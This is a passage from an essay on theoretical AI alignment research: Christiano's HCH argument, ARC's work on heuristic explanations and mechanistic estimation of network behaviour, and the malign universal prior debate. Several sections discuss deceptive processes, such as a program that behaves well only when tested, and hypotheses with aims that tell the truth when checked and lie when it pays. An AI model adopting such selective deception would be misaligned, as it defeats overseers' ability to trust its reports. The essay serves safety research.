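Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the code of a simulation that contains our whole universe. Discovering the code by ordinary science might have taken tens of thousands of years, but given the code and a video of ourselves that it produces, we might find ourselves in the simulation within a few years. The right correspondence might be obvious once we saw it. This comparison is the best argument for the premise, because checking a correspondence is often easier than discovering the model. But they wanted a procedure that would work for any model, and they didn't have one.

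Cryptography provides a harder case. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that, roughly speaking, nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code except what it outputs. If f were scrambled this way, HCH could study it for ever without finding the correspondence. ARC plans to avoid the problem by watching training and recording each new piece of structure as it appears. HCH could do the same, since the search is part of C. A search that tries the shortest programs first would also tend to find the plain version before a scrambled one, because scrambling makes programs longer. Neural network training doesn't try programs in order of length, so this second defence doesn't cover the systems that matter most.

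The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) turns the hope about computing time into the precise conjecture that, for every training algorithm, there is an explaining algorithm that observes it and takes at most a constant multiple of its time. If the two take equally long, adding the explanation doubles the total computing time.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who returned to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) as executive director in 2026, calls this much the riskier of ARC's two main bets and gives it less than a 50% chance of success. He sees reason for optimism because mathematicians have found thousands of surprising patterns by hand and have reliably managed to explain them by hand, so automated search may be able to explain the patterns it finds. The evidence from neural networks is less encouraging so far. ARC's *AlgZoo* includes models with fewer than 1,500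 parameters that nobody has fully explained, even though they take very little computation to train.

An explainer could also waste its effort. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, gives an example in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has not connected the two facts. An explainer that looks for the deepest account of them might use all its resources rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity, and never reach the part of the model that produces plans to deceive people.

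ARC replied in 2026 that the explanation should describe only the structure that training put into the model and be about as large as the model. A separate estimator then uses the explanation to answer questions, and works out unimportant details only when a question needs them. This plan is clearer than the one ARC had in 2025, but it assumes that an explainer can recognise structure when it appears.

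### Whether everything that works has an explanation

If f worked for no reason, there would be no correspondence to find. Shimi noticed that Christiano's argument relies on the conjecture that every good heuristic has a simple enough explanation. Shimi believes the conjecture but wanted readers to see that the argument depends on it.

In 2019 Christiano expected some good methods to have no clean argument that people could understand. By 2026 he thought it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. The two views are compatible because the explanations ARC now looks for don't have to be understandable to people. They may be as large as the network they explain and written in a formal language that only an algorithm can use.

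*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) began ARC's work on such explanations. It studies *heuristic arguments*, which give a good estimate without proving anything. Twin primes, p and p + 2, are a standard example. Near a large number N, about one number in ln N is prime. If we assume that p and p + 2 are prime independently of each other, we expect about 6,250 pairs below one million. But they aren't independent, because if p is odd then p + 2 is odd too, which makes it more likely to be prime. Correcting for this, and for similar effects of division by 3, 5 and so on, raises the estimate to about 8,250, compared with a true count of 8,169.

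An argument like this explains the count well enough that nothing about it remains surprising. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that there is a reason for every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for instance, we would expect somebody to find out why.

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) states a precise version for *reversible circuits*, which turn each string of bits into a string of the same length and never give two inputs the same output. For a circuit on strings of 3n bits, the coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

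With n = 10, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, inputs that end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved randomly, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such outputs. The chance of getting none would be about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Yet some circuits produce none for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns ten final zeros into ten final ones.

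The conjecture is that a fast checking program exists with two properties:

- For every circuit with the coincidence, some reasonably short text persuades the checker to accept the circuit.
- For 99% of random circuits, no text does.

The text serves as the explanation. If we replaced 99% with 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that whenever nothing satisfies a certain kind of condition, there is a short proof of this. Most computer scientists have long thought that NP = coNP is false. The 99% version allows the checker to make some mistakes, as a heuristic argument can. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, given one more plausible assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself.

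ARC suspects that the conjecture can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics even if it is true, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. In that case, the only way to support the conjecture would be to find a checker that seems to work.

Even if the conjecture is true, it isn't enough for HCH. It guarantees that a short explanation exists, but not that anyone can find it. An explanation could also show why a circuit avoids certain outputs without identifying what any part of the circuit represents. For f, HCH needs an explanation, in words people can use, that identifies a certain row as representing the market opening.

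### Estimating a network's behaviour from its weights

ARC tests its ideas by trying to predict what a network does on average without relying on samples of its behaviour. Suppose a program takes 20-bit inputs, a rough analysis of its code suggests an average output of 0, and it outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs. A Bayesian would conclude that it probably outputs 1 on nearly all inputs. ARC's *mechanistic* estimator would revise its estimate only for those 100 inputs, giving an average of 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001. Its estimate would rise to 1 only after it was given an explanation of why the program always outputs 1.

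This looks perverse, but it protects against a program that behaves well only when someone is testing it. Knowing the structure can also greatly reduce the number of runs needed for an estimate. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent failures, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need around 10¹⁸ runs to detect it. Someone who knows the structure can estimate the probability of each failure separately, using about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

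ARC's *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that, given a suitable explanation, a mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well as sampling in the same time. In 2025 ARC found estimators that do this for several problems with random components, such as estimating the permanent of a matrix whose entries are randomly 1 or −1.

The best result so far concerns neural networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives an algorithm that estimates a network's average output without running the network. It starts from a description of the inputs as bell curves, then works out the averages, spreads and most important correlations of the units, one layer at a time.

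For a network n units wide, the algorithm is about n times faster than sampling at the same accuracy, provided the network is wide enough for its depth. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, in tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the algorithm sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling needed. With the computation for 10,000 samples, it could sometimes estimate a probability of one in a million to within 30%, while sampling would have a 99% chance of never seeing the event.

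This is good evidence that one can learn about a network's behaviour without watching it. It is much weaker evidence that everything has an explanation, because a random network contains no learned structure to explain. The algorithm tracks only the simplest departures from a bell curve, and in a trained network more complicated ones can matter more. By late 2025 ARC had made substantial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained, but hadn't solved that case. In 2026 ARC said that it did not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem in which an estimator must use learned structure. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) reports that methods that use the model's internals beat plain sampling on language models of one to four layers, but those models are tiny by current standards.

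Matolcsi's deeper objection is that some of what a network does has no explanation inside the network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in American politics, but the model contains only the resulting pattern. ARC has to accept such patterns as brute facts. But if it also accepts "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to" as a brute fact, it has explained nothing that matters for safety.

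According to the 2026 reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, ARC would accept only simple facts about the data and derive the rest. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so ARC would have to derive it. The reply is plausible, but it relies on simplicity to separate real facts about the world from convenient summaries, much as Christiano's Bayesian does when choosing between (a) and (b).

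### Hypotheses with aims of their own

Suppose f contains a process that has told the truth on every question anyone could check. A Bayesian who applied the same reasoning as for the mathematician's intuitions might put the odds at 32 to 1 that the process is honest about everything else.

Wei Dai objected that odds of 32 to 1 aren't good enough for a system that relies on many such judgments. Each has about a 3% chance of being wrong, so if HCH made 100 of them independently, it would have a 95% chance of trusting at least one dishonest process. Christiano answered that a process that is wrong about unchecked facts is usually harmless, and becomes dangerous only if it is choosing its answers to achieve some goal.

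But these odds assume that an exception for unchecked cases takes extra bits to state, which may not be true of a process with aims. Someone who wants to exploit your trust will tell the truth when you can check and lie when it benefits them, without a separate rule for each case. The exception follows from the aim, so a description that includes the aim needs no extra bits for the exception. The Bayesian can reject such a process only by recognising the aim.

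Christiano's argument that the *universal prior* is malign takes this further. The universal prior treats every computer program as a hypothesis about the data and gives shorter programs more weight. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* presents the argument with two imaginary universes. In Predictoria, someone uses the universal prior to make important decisions. Adversaria has simple laws, and intelligent life has spread throughout it. Its inhabitants want to influence other universes, so they simulate people like the predictor in Predictoria. Each simulation matches the real data until an important moment, then departs from it to serve the inhabitants' purposes.

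A short program can describe Adversaria, because its laws and starting conditions determine its inhabitants and the simulations they run. The program must also specify which simulation produces the data, but a program that describes Predictoria directly needs a similar addition to specify where in Predictoria the data come from. Wei Dai argues that each simulation therefore gets about as much weight as the real Predictoria. If Adversaria runs a trillion simulations, together they would outweigh the real Predictoria by a trillion to one, or about 40 bits.

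John Wentworth replied that the universal prior has the usual Bayesian guarantee on total loss, so a hypothesis that keeps making bad predictions loses its influence. Simulators with a 40-bit lead over the honest hypothesis would lose about 10 bits each time they gave the true outcome a probability of 1 in 1,000, so they could do this only about four times before losing their lead. Wentworth added that the guarantee fails if the world depends on the predictor's own outputs, and concluded that the malign prior is mostly a symptom of this more general problem.

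Christiano accepted the guarantee but pointed out that it limits the number of bad predictions, not the damage they do. Simulators could stay honest for years and lie only when a decision is too important to get wrong even once. If nobody learns the right answer to some question, they can lie about it without losing any bits. HCH most needs f's record to support answers to questions of this kind.

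The argument still makes demanding assumptions about Adversaria, which must be simple, develop life fairly early, have a great deal of computing power, and contain beings who care about influencing universes they can never visit. Its simulators also lose credibility each time an important moment passes without interference. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* concludes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw but that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice. It explains the change of mind by noting that a reasoner using the universal prior doesn't expect to run on a computer inside the universe it is predicting. Such a reasoner would find its own existence so surprising that it may take strange explanations of it too seriously.

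Some researchers think a better theory would remove most of the simulators' advantage. In one proposal, hypotheses describe the universe directly, without having to specify where the observer's data come from. Christiano agreed that this would help but doubted it would be enough. A cautious system could refuse to act whenever its plausible hypotheses disagree, but this works only if the honest hypothesis is still among them. If it were more than about 30 bits behind, it would have less than a billionth of the total weight.

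Christiano also thinks the malign prior is unlikely to matter much in realistic cases, because a reasoner whose hypotheses contain much cleverer minds could have used the same computing power to be cleverer itself. HCH is meant to avoid this problem by knowing whatever the minds in its hypotheses know, including their aims. But this can't be a premise in an argument that HCH is universal, because it is the conclusion to be proved. A proof might avoid the circularity by starting with small computations and using HCH's dominance over each size to establish its dominance over the next. This would also require that no harmful aim stays hidden until it is spread over a computation too large for HCH to dominate.

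### What a proof or a refutation would have to show

A proof would first have to define a reasoner with limited computing power, a prior for it, and a rule for which ascriptions of belief are reasonable. It would then have to show that, for every program a search like C could return, including programs with aims of their own, a reasoner with a fixed multiple of C's computing power reaches beliefs that the observer still trusts whatever the observer learns about f. This must hold for facts that nobody checks, since existing theorems cover predictions that somebody scores. A result about typical or random programs wouldn't be enough, because C chooses its program from a huge number of candidates. A further proof would have to show that people with 15 minutes each can do what the reasoner does.

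A refutation needs only one family of searches that grow without limit. In each search, f must contain a fact that the observer has good reason to trust and that a reasonable procedure can extract, but that every reasoner with the fixed multiple of C's budget misses.

A scrambled program comes close to being a counterexample. Nobody can efficiently read anything from its code, but a procedure that did so would have to do the hard computation itself, so it wouldn't count as reasonable. If a short secret key made the program's internal state easy to read, however, a procedure with the key written into it would need very little computation. HCH might still have no practical way to find the key. Whether this refutes the claim depends on whether such a procedure is reasonable, which Christiano's definition leaves open. The critic would also have to show that a realistic search finds such programs,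 and that someone who watched the whole search wouldn't learn the key.
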